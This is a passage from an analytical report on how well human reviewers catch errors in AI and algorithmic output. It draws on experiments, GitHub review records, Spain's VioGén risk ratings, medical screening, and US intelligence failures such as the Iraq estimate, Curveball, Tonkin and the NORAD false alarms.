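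Readers who think less of an author do not necessarily check the work more closely. In the manager experiment, managers caught 41 per cent of errors whether they believed the draft came from an AI tool or a human employee, though the margin of error allows for a difference of about four percentage points in either direction. Yet managers in the AI-tool group were more likely to say that knowing the source had affected their review, with an average rating of 3.7 out of 5, against 3.4 in the human-employee group.

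Goulas and colleagues found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour in teachers, who rated the AI below a colleague but corrected its harsh scores less than a colleague's. An organisation that requires AI labels should therefore measure whether reviewers catch more errors, rather than ask them whether they are more careful, because their answers could be wrong.

Some readers also miss or forget the label. About a quarter of managers in both the AI-tool and human-employee groups could not correctly identify the author afterwards. Readers would probably miss or forget a brief note at the end of a staff paper more often than the introduction these managers had just read.

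### A human signature on an AI draft

Many organisations require a person to sign off on AI work. The signature could make the next reader less careful if that reader assumes the signer checked the facts. Wiles and colleagues came close to testing this by comparing the same text under a human name and labelled as AI output. Across all managers, the human name did not lower the detection rate. Among managers whose organisation chart included AI agents, the rate was about five percentage points higher with the human name than with the AI label, though that group was small.

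Their experiment does not isolate the effect of a signature, because the managers who saw a human name believed a human had written the draft. No manager was told that an AI had written it and a person had approved it. Managers in the AI-tool group also believed they had used the tool themselves, so the groups differed in the manager's own part in the work as well as in the draft's supposed author. Goulas and colleagues likewise labelled each score as coming from either a colleague or an AI, never from an AI with a colleague's approval.

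In a direct test, researchers would give reviewers the same AI draft but describe its history differently. They would tell some reviewers that nobody had checked it, some that a named colleague had signed it, and others that the colleague had checked it against the sources and then signed it. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the signature, and comparing the last two would show how much a stated check adds. Researchers could then vary the signer's rank.

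It is sensible to check a signed draft less if the signer really did check it. Suppose 5 per cent of AI drafts contain an error and a reader believes the signer caught 60 per cent of these, leaving errors in 2 per cent of drafts. With the costs and search speed in Lijo's example, the reader should spend about four minutes on each draft, instead of the nine an unchecked draft would need. If the signer in fact checked nothing, about 2.1 per cent of drafts would still contain an error after the reader's check, compared with 0.85 per cent if the reader had known the drafts were unchecked.

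A superior's signature might have a stronger effect. *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI supervisors* (2024) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants, who were more willing to follow unethical instructions from a human supervisor than from an AI one. By analogy, staff who would question an AI's recommendation might accept it once their commander has endorsed it. But obeying an instruction differs from checking a document, and no manager in Wiles and colleagues' experiment was checking a superior's work.

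## Records and surveys from review chains in use

Software projects keep unusually full records of who checked what. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, someone proposes changes to a project by submitting a pull request for another person to review. The reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or comment. AI coding agents now submit many of these requests, so the records show how people treat a machine's work over months of ordinary reviewing.

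In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Their 11,429 reviews came from about seven months of 2025. The researchers compared each person's reviews from an early period with those from a late period.

Reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of the time in the early period and 36.8 per cent in the late one. Approvals rose more between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent. Over the same span, requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. While 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving, 28 per cent became less so.

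| AI agent | Reviewers | Early approval rate | Change (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's rise is clearly different from zero. In the late period, all four agents have rates of about 37 or 38 per cent (each starting rate plus its change). Reviewers may have been stricter with Copilot at first and later treated the agents alike, but the Codex and Cursor groups are too small to be sure.

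### Fading scrutiny or justified trust

If the agents' code improved during 2025, reviewers were right to approve more of it. All four agents received updates that year, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They still argue that the pattern fits habituation (people checking less out of habit) better than justified trust.

The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. This argument is weak because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on than one who sends it back, so comments should fall as approvals rise, however carefully people read. It can also be reasonable to inspect less when the work gets better, as Lijo's model of checking time predicts.

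In January, reviewers approved people's pull requests 37.8 per cent of the time and agents' requests to the same projects 30.7 per cent of the time. By June, the rate for agents had risen to about 10 percentage points above the rate for people, which had fallen to 29.1 per cent. Since approvals of people's requests fell, the rise for agents was not simply the result of reviewers becoming more lenient overall.

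This is one of the few real-world comparisons between a machine's work and a human's, but something other than scrutiny could also have changed. If programmers handed more of their routine changes to agents, the requests they still wrote themselves would have been harder to get right. Approval rates would then have diverged even if reviewers were as careful as ever. The agents' requests stayed about the same size, but size is not a reliable measure of difficulty.

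The rise also followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date. This suggests that the reviewers changed, not the code, though the two explanations are hard to separate because each person gained experience as the months passed. Reviewers could also have improved with experience. Someone who has read 50 of an agent's requests may know where it usually goes wrong and check those places quickly.

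The records contain little information about how long people spent reading. The median time between an agent's request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time the request spent in a queue.

The trend in approvals is therefore well supported, but its cause remains unclear. Researchers could determine the cause by comparing how many faults later turned up in code approved in the early and late periods, or by testing reviewers with deliberately planted errors in both periods.

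### VioGén and the police

Spain's Interior Ministry has used a system called VioGén since 2007 to rate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a form. The 2019 version of the form had 35 risk indicators, each marked as present or absent. A formula weights the answers and gives one of five risk levels: "unappreciated" (no risk detected), low, medium, high or extreme. The level determines what protection the police give her.

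According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), officers kept the automatic rating in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, concluded that VioGén was in practice an automated system with "minimal and inconsistent human oversight". But Eticas had no access to the police data and took the 95 per cent figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona.

Officials were still giving a figure of about 95 per cent a decade later, according to New York Times reporting carried in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The ministry has since introduced a new protocol, VioGén-2, through the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reports that another is on the way. The 95 per cent figure may not hold for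 either new protocol.

The figure also overstates agreement, because the rules Eticas examined let officers raise a rating but not lower it. An officer who thought a rating was too high had to leave it alone, and that would appear in the records as acceptance.

Keeping most ratings may have been sensible. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) reviews the evidence up to late 2022. Martínez Garay led the review team of lawyers and statisticians at two universities in Valencia. The paper describes a study, by people involved in running VioGén, that followed 407 cases for three months. Of the 211 women rated "unappreciated", 3 reported new violence, compared with 17 of the 196 rated higher. An officer who left every "unappreciated" rating unchanged would rarely have seen a report of new violence afterwards, although the study missed any violence that women did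 not report.

The killings are weaker evidence against the ratings than they may seem, because the women who died were more likely than others to have had a rating of medium or above. The Star reports that 55 of the 98 women whose killings officials reviewed had a negligible or low rating, but those two levels covered between 87 and 94 per cent of all active cases from 2015 to 2021, according to figures in the Eticas audit. To do better than the formula, officers would have had to pick out a few women from tens of thousands with the same rating.

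Martínez Garay gives risk ratings for 16 women whose partners or former partners killed them in 2019 and 2020 after an earlier complaint. In two of these cases, officers had raised the formula's rating, once from "unappreciated" to low and once from low to medium. Two cases are too few to estimate how often officers override the formula, but they show that an officer can be right to raise a rating and still set it too low.

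### What prosecutors and judges did with the rating

Judges can also use the police's VioGén rating when they decide whether to order a man to stay away from a woman or hold him in custody. When VioGén detects a risk of homicide or a risk to children, it automatically adds a request to the police assessment for prosecutors and judges to consider a forensic reassessment. In that reassessment, a forensic doctor fills in the same form again but combines the result with interviews and clinical judgement.

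Martínez Garay obtained the results of 117 reassessments from between March 2021 and March 2022. The doctors' form gave the same level as the police in 53 cases, a higher one in 40 and a lower one in 24. Police could not lower a rating, so only increases can be compared. The doctors gave a higher level about a third of the time, while police raised about one rating in twenty.

That does not mean the police should have raised a third of their ratings. Judges said they mainly asked for reassessments in doubtful or serious cases. The doctors also had better evidence, because they could interview the accused man, who often says nothing to the police, and they saw the woman when she was likely to be calmer. The heads of two forensic units told Martínez Garay's team that a different result did not mean the police had done their work badly. Nobody checked which rating was more accurate.

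This second check was also rare. Spanish courts received 37,270 requests for protection measures in 2021, but there were only 117 reassessments in a roughly similar period. Judges blamed a shortage of staff, but the heads of the forensic units in Valencia and Alicante said they had enough people and that judges did not ask for reassessments.

Prosecutors and defence lawyers could also ask for a reassessment, but only one court in the Valencia region recalled such a request, which came from a victim's lawyer. Staffing remains a problem nationally. Europa Press' *Fiscalía ve un "avance significativo" en uso de pulseras para maltratadores* (2026) reports that prosecutors have warned of deficits in the forensic units.

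Judges seem to have relied on the rating much less than the police did. Martínez Garay's team interviewed 9 of the 16 judges who handled these cases in the Valencia region. The judges described the rating as one factor among several, along with statements from both parties, medical reports, witnesses and criminal records. Most left it to court staff to look up the case in VioGén. A judge in Málaga, quoted in a news report that Alliance for Hope reposted, said she sometimes issued a restraining order when the rating was negligible or low, and sometimes found no danger when it was medium or high.

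Appeal rulings show that the weight of a rating depended on the court. The team found 104 relevant ones:

- In Madrid, judges generally wanted other evidence as well. In one case they ordered no protection despite an extreme rating, because nothing else pointed to a risk and the man and woman contradicted each other.
- In Cádiz, the court imposed restraining orders even when the police rating was the only evidence so far, and even when that rating was low.
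- In Málaga, two rulings dismissed VioGén as lacking scientific support.

These judges had their own evidence and a separate legal question to answer, which was whether there were signs that a crime had taken place. That may explain why they felt free to depart from the rating. But the evidence about the rating's influence consists of what some judges said about themselves and a small number of appealed cases. To measure that influence, researchers would need to compare similar cases with different ratings, or with none, as Albright did for bail decisions.

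A risk rating can also influence a decision to refuse protection. An article on the website of reframe[Tech] describes a mother who asked a judge to stop her husband from visiting their children. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk as low, and seven months later the man killed the children. The judge might have refused anyway, but used the police rating as a reason without a second assessment of the risk.

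### A screening tool whose errors staff noticed

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better than chance at recognising a screening tool's mistakes. Since 2016, the tool has helped call workers decide whether the county should investigate a report of a child at risk. It uses the family's records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an override.

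For a time, a technical fault fed the wrong data into some of these calculations. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They worked out the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores staff saw. Call workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

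Unlike the VioGén figure, the study shows which pieces of advice were wrong, but only in a narrow sense. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have shown with the right data, not if the tool had rated a family as safe when a child was in danger, or the reverse.

The staff also had a good chance of noticing this kind of error because they had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records. A score based on faulty data might not fit what they knew. If the records themselves had been wrong, the tool and the call worker could have made the same mistake. An officer who receives a finished AI draft without its sources is in a worse position to notice errors than these call workers were.

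Staff still objected even though they needed a supervisor's approval, which is encouraging, but the requirement may have deterred some of them. The study does not show how many justified overrides staff never requested, or how carefully supervisors examined the requests they received.

### Breast screening with AI as one reader

Breast screening allows a closer look at how later reviewers treat AI advice. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a panel discusses any that either radiologist flags and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some programmes have tried AI as an additional reader or in place of one of the radiologists.

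In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI system each read mammograms from about 55,000 women in 2021 and 2022. Any of these three readers could send a case to a panel. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared what happened to cases that only one reader had flagged.

| | Flagged only by one radiologist | Flagged only by AI |
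|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to the panel | 1,858 | 1,886 |
| Women recalled | 263 (14.2%) | 86 (4.6%) |
| Cancers found among them | 9 (3.4% of recalls) | 19 (22% of recalls) |

The panel was about three times as likely to recall a woman when a radiologist had raised the concern as when only the AI had. Yet the few AI-only cases it recalled included more than twice as many cancers. The panel seems to have demanded stronger evidence before acting on a concern that only the AI had raised, which is the opposite of automation bias.

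The panel may still have been right to dismiss the other 1,800 AI-only cases. The AI may have flagged many marks that an experienced radiologist could easily rule out, for example by looking at a woman's earlier mammograms. If so, the panel would have recalled only the most suspicious cases, and a high share of those would have turned out to be cancer even if the panel had judged every case correctly.

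To find out, researchers would need to follow the women the panel did not recall and count later cancers in the same part of the breast. If these cancers were more common among the unrecalled women flagged only by the AI than among those flagged only by a radiologist, the panel probably discounted the AI too much.

The screening results also show that later review can fail by rejecting good advice. Whether a panel defers to a machine or discounts it may depend on whether the advice calls for further action. Following the AI in screening meant calling a woman back for tests, while following a low VioGén rating meant doing nothing more. A busy reviewer may find it easier to accept advice that creates no extra work, though none of these studies tested that explanation.

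### What an override rate can show

VioGén's 95 per cent acceptance rate has become a standard example of people deferring to a machine. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 yes-or-no ratings, 50 of them wrong. Three offices each override 50 ratings, and a fourth overrides none.

| Office | Wrong ratings corrected | Right ratings spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only wrong ratings | 50 | 0 | 0 |
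| Half of its overrides are correct | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Overrides at random | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The first three offices all override 5 per cent of ratings, but one removes every error and another nearly doubles them. The office that never overrides does better than the one that overrides at random. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are correct. With VioGén the harms are unequal, because raising a rating unnecessarily takes up police time, while failing to raise one that is too low can lead to a death. Officers could therefore be right to override many ratings that later turn out to have been correct.

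To tell these offices apart, an auditor has to know which ratings were wrong, and a record of agreement alone cannot show that.

Judging whether a decision was right requires evidence independent of that decision, which is often hard to get. If police protect a woman rated at high risk and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. A woman whom a screening panel sends home has no biopsy to show whether the panel was right. An intelligence agency may not learn for years whether a country had acquired a technology. An organisation can get round some of these problems by following up a random sample of cases, including those in which everyone agreed, or by having experts judge the cases without seeing the machine's answer.

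A low override rate can also reflect rules or pressure from above. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that determined what help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy caseloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides because these attracted attention from higher up. An adviser who kept a classification might therefore have disagreed with it. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* relays the case from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor.

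The same briefing says the 95 per cent agreement in Spain may reflect justified trust, but questions how much independent judgement is left. Better records would help answer this. Kaan Esendemir, an enterprise architect, told People Managing People that when someone overrides an AI, companies usually record the final outcome but not always the disagreement. If companies also recorded the person's reason and the evidence that person had seen, an auditor could later check whether the objection was sound. The auditor would still have to look at cases without objections to find errors everybody missed.

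### What workers and managers report

Most workplaces have no such records, so surveys are often the only evidence of how people use AI. The largest, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66 per cent said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. More important for later review, 57 per cent said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own.

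Founder Reports' *How AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager's Workload* presents an April 2026 survey of 2,078 US workers. The survey found that 57 per cent of managers had fixed or redone a colleague's work that relied too heavily on AI, compared with 38 per cent of non-managers. Among vice-presidents and top executives, the figure was 63 per cent. In the whole sample, 77 per cent said they reviewed a colleague's AI-assisted work more carefully than work done entirely by a person.

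Taken at face value, these answers suggest that the first person in the chain checks too little and later ones make up for it. Managers do find errors that the first person missed. But they also read more of other people's work than junior staff do, so they have more chances to come across a bad piece. Their higher figure therefore does not show that they are better at catching errors, or that they catch most of them.

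People who say they review AI work with extra care may not actually do so. In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers said that an AI label affected their review more than a human label did, but the AI label did not help them catch more errors. If many employees hide their use of AI, their managers will also read some of that work without knowing that it needs extra care.

It is hard to estimate a rate from the answers about unchecked output, because someone who once copied an AI's suggestion for a meeting title and someone who forwards whole reports unread could both say they had relied on AI without evaluating it. Founder Reports also cites a Clear Spark Digital survey in which only 17 per cent of Americans said they always verified information from AI, but the rest could include people who check only the claims that matter. Neither result measures the share of documents that reach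 a supervisor unchecked.

People may also understate habits that make them look careless or dishonest, even in an anonymous survey. The more serious problem is that managers can remember the bad reports they rewrote, but can't count the ones that seemed fine to them and went up the chain with their approval.

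## Intelligence failures before AI

Investigators can sometimes count the errors that managers missed, because they start work after the truth has come out. Their reports on US intelligence failures describe weak first judgements that gained authority as they moved up chains of command made up entirely of people. These cases provide a baseline for judging AI's effect.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

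In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no sign of the mobile biological weapons plants that the agencies had described. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that the estimate's main judgements were either overstated or not supported by the underlying reporting.

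Few documents went through more review than a National Intelligence Estimate. The agencies commented on a draft and met to settle their differences, outside readers examined it, and a board chaired by the CIA director approved it, which usually took several months. For the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the agencies had about three weeks and held one long meeting, but the Silberman-Robb Commission concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the rush did not substantially affect the judgements.

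Both inquiries blamed "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on older ones "without carrying forward the uncertainties", as the Senate committee put it (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*). This is uncertainty absorption repeated over several years.

The chemical weapons judgement had at least three layers. Analysts estimated that Iraq had between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents, mostly because its records did not account for everything it had once made and because it could make more. They also concluded, mainly from satellite pictures of vehicles moving material at ammunition depots, that Iraq had produced much of this stock in the past year. That inference depended on a further assumption that the material was chemical weapons, but it was ordinary military supplies.

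Some of the apparent increase in activity at suspected Iraqi weapons sites came from increased satellite coverage. Between 2001 and 2002 the US more than doubled its imagery collection against these sites. The analysts did not know how far coverage had grown, so they mistook more pictures of the depots for more activity there. Readers of the finished estimate saw a tonnage and an upward trend, and had no reason to ask how often the satellites had passed over.

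Analysts' confidence about one weapons programme also raised their confidence about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Silberman-Robb Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little chemical weapons activity. An informant's reports on biological weapons then pushed them back, because they reasoned that a country hiding one programme was probably hiding the other. A policymaker could easily have treated the two judgements as separate evidence of Iraq's intentions, although both relied partly on the same informant.

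The agencies agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, but for incompatible reasons, which the phrase "most agencies believe" concealed. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and said they would not have reached the conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department, which had more nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were not for centrifuges but that Iraq's other activity was enough to support the conclusion. If both sides were right about the evidence they discounted, neither the tubes nor the other activity was enough to support it.

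The CIA had asked the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center about the tubes. The center advised that their specifications were too precise for rockets, which strengthened the case that they were for centrifuges. But its analysts later admitted that they had not known the specifications of the Iraqi rocket, or of the Italian rocket it was modelled on. Readers further up the chain of command received an expert confirmation, with no sign that the experts had not made the comparison it depended on.

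The estimate did contain caveats. In one, the agencies admitted that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War, but this came on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Officials also dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the summary when they tried to make it consistent with a paper they were writing for the public.

### Curveball

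The informant, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and refused to let the Americans interview him, but it passed its notes to the DIA's human intelligence service. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA service sent out almost 100 reports from him.

The wording grew firmer as his claims moved up the chain:

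| Date | Source of the statement | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Special intelligence report | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, but "cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents |
| September 2002 | CIA Director George Tenet, to senators | "we know" that Iraq can produce agents in mobile units |
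| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" mobile plants, according to multiple sources |

In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile plants to the United Nations Security Council as part of the case against Iraq.

The wording had strengthened much more than the evidence. Three other informants had each supplied one report on mobile plants. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts began using the report again two months later, and it ended up in both the estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended meetings to check the speech, but did not realise that the material under discussion came from the fabricator.

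Nobody had properly checked Curveball. The DIA's human intelligence service considered itself a "conduit" and left checking him to analysts. The analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but they could not confirm that he had been where he said he was. Each office assumed that another was responsible for the part it could not check.

There were warnings about Curveball. An American who met him in May 2000 thought Curveball had a hangover and noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the foreign service handling him had said he spoke none. In 2001, satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that the mobile plants in his account supposedly took. Analysts discounted this, speculating that the wall was temporary and meant to deceive the US. A second foreign service warned in April 2002 that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators,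 though it still believed much of his account. That autumn, a representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up.

The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the case against Iraq had other sources. He did not know how much of it depended on Curveball.

In December 2002 an officer from his division argued at a CIA meeting that the agency should not rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The assistant to the CIA's deputy director who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case. The assistant's written summary began with the agencies' finding that Curveball was credible after "an exhaustive review", and mentioned only later that the foreign service might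 be lowering its opinion of him.

The commission concluded that criticism of Curveball became milder when it was put in writing and as it rose through the CIA. It found no evidence that the agency's leaders passed the doubts to Powell. It is uncertain exactly how far up the doubts went. The division chief said he had warned both the deputy director, John McLaughlin, and Tenet shortly before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember any such meeting, and Tenet denied discussing Curveball with the division chief.

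Investigators discredited the claim once they looked outside the reports. In 2003 analysts went to Iraq and interviewed his former supervisors, friends and family. They learned that his employer had fired him in 1995, and that he had been abroad in 1998 when, he claimed, he witnessed a fatal accident at a biological weapons site. In January 2004, travel records confirmed that he had been abroad. When the CIA finally questioned him that March, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports in May. The picture of the wall had been available since 2001, but it had not changed analysts' minds because they had a ready excuse for it.

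### The Gulf of Tonkin intercepts

Doubts about Curveball weakened as they moved up the chain, while senior officials in the Gulf of Tonkin affair never received most of the evidence.

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS Maddox. Two nights later, the Maddox and another American destroyer reported a second attack, which President Lyndon Johnson cited when he asked Congress to authorise military action in Vietnam. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been intercepting North Vietnamese messages, and its reports appeared to confirm the second attack. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, written decades later, the NSA historian Hanyok re-examined the original material and concluded that the second attack never happened.

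One intercept had been especially persuasive. A field station had translated a North Vietnamese message as reporting the loss of two "comrades". NSA headquarters merged this with a separate message and sent officials a version that referred to the loss of two "ships", so it read like an account of a sea battle that night. Hanyok also found that NSA staff left about 90 per cent of the relevant intercepts out of the main reports they gave to policymakers. The full set indicated that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night salvaging boats damaged on 2 August.

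A careful official could have read those reports repeatedly without finding the error, because the wording was clear, the source was a secret intercept, and nothing on the page showed that someone had joined two messages together. Only readers who asked for the separate translations or the omitted messages had a chance of noticing.

Why the staff did this is disputed. According to a press account in History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok*, based on two people familiar with the research, NSA officers deliberately distorted the intelligence to cover up their own mistakes. But Hanyok also describes staff who believed in the attack and explained away evidence that did not fit. Louis Giles, the agency's policy director, wrote a rebuttal to some of Hanyok's claims, but in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) he accepted that Hanyok had strengthened the case that there was no second attack.

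### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

The officers who watched for a Soviet nuclear attack also received false reports, and they had only minutes to judge them. They judged them correctly because they could see other evidence.

The North American air defence command (NORAD) collected data from satellites, which detect the heat of a missile launch, and from radars, which track the missile in flight. Its computers processed the data and sent a summary to three other command posts, including the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers could compare NORAD's summary with some of the evidence behind it.

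On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack intended for testing got into NORAD's live warning system. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and a backup post all showed a massive Soviet strike. The same computer had supplied all of the screens, so their agreement was not evidence that the attack was real.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command had noticed inconsistencies. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars and satellites were working and had detected none. Officers declared the warning false in under six minutes, according to Brown, or eight, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

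On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in a NORAD communications computer began to insert the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles, then 200. When its officers telephoned NORAD, staff there saw no attack, because their own display received its data by another route. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, gives three reasons why the officers concluded that the data were wrong: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow any plausible pattern of attack, and different posts saw different numbers. At one point, the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

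The telephone call helped in 1980 because NORAD's display was unaffected. In 1979, a call would have reached people looking at the same simulated attack. Asking a colleague helped only when the colleague had separate information, whereas checking the sensors exposed the error both times.

People began to act before these checks were complete. Within two minutes of the first warning on 3 June, Strategic Air Command had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. It gave the same order when the fault recurred on 6 June. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off on 3 June after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. At the time, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack. After these false alarms, the officer had to compare NORAD's summary with the direct sensor data before alerting them, under most conditions.

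One false warning nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, described it in a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). By his account, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report about 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, the aide called a third time to say other warning systems showed no launches. The archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, while PBS puts the 1979 one shortly before 9 a.m.

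### Why the sensors settled the question

The officers learned a great deal from the blank sensor displays, because a real attack would almost certainly have shown up on them. Suppose an officer thinks an attack and a false alarm are equally likely. If working sensors would miss one large attack in 100, and always show nothing when there is no attack, a blank display cuts the chance of an attack from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. Rereading NORAD's summary leaves it at 50 per cent, because the summary would contain the same numbers whether or not there was an attack.

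Searches in Iraq also found nothing, but analysts believed that Iraq was very good at hiding things. If searchers would miss a hidden weapons plant nine times in ten, an empty search lowers the chance that the plant exists only slightly, from, say, 50 per cent to about 47 per cent. A CIA memo even cited years of unsuccessful UN searches as a sign that the plants were "well hidden". New evidence can correct a judgement only if reviewers have some idea beforehand of what would count against that judgement.

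The missile officers also had more practice with false alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America, in addition to thousands of routine ones. Iraq analysts had learned the opposite lesson from underestimating Iraq's weapons before the 1991 war. Missile officers could also find out within about half an hour whether an attack was real, while analysts could wait years to learn whether a secret laboratory existed.

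### Political pressure and shared assumptions

The failure in Iraq may have had causes other than deference between layers. The US government was preparing for war, and analysts may have written what they thought it wanted. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence by policymakers.

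The Silberman-Robb Commission found no case in which analysts changed a judgement under political pressure, and everyone it interviewed about the weapons judgements denied doing so. These findings are useful evidence against direct orders, but weaker evidence against subtler influence, which people may not notice or want to admit. One official said that the Energy Department "did not want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The commission also had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, a limit quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*.

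The timing suggests that pressure was not the whole explanation. The agencies began to raise their estimate of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, soon after Curveball's first reports and well before the push for war. Pressure may have done more to protect the judgement afterwards than to produce it. When one analyst argued in late 2003 that Curveball had lied, his office director accused him of "making waves", and the analyst later had to leave the unit.

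Shared assumptions explain more of the original error. Nearly everyone believed that Saddam Hussein still had the weapons, partly because he had used and hidden them before. Many analysts told the commission they could not see how they would have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. The agreement among foreign services was less independent than it seemed, because they had exchanged reports and even analysis, sometimes without revealing their sources. An extra reviewer with the same beliefs and reports would probably have approved the estimate, even after reading it closely and without seeing anyone else's verdict.

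Still, the State Department's intelligence bureau, the Energy Department and the Air Force each dissented from parts of the estimate, and the commission judged their positions at least somewhat closer to the truth. The dissenters could draw on different expertise, which suggests that the shared assumption, though strong, did not make the error inevitable.

### What the inquiries cannot measure

Investigators chose the Iraq and Tonkin cases because something had gone badly wrong. When a supervisor stops a false claim at the first review, there is usually no inquiry, so these reports cannot show how often layered review succeeds. Measuring that would require a random sample of old assessments, including those that proved correct. Knowing the outcome also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Curveball's hangover seems significant now, but truthful informants also drink, and officers may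 have raised similar doubts about many sources who turned out to be reliable.

The missile warnings are unusual because officials counted the alarms that staff dismissed. Hart and Goldwater list only four of the events between January 1979 and June 1980 as leading to a higher-level threat assessment conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, adds a fifth, the alarm of 6 June 1980. None led to a conference at the final level, which would have brought in the president.

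Even this record covers only false warnings. No attack took place, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater asked whether staff busy tracing false data would have recognised a real attack that followed it, but no one could tell from these incidents.

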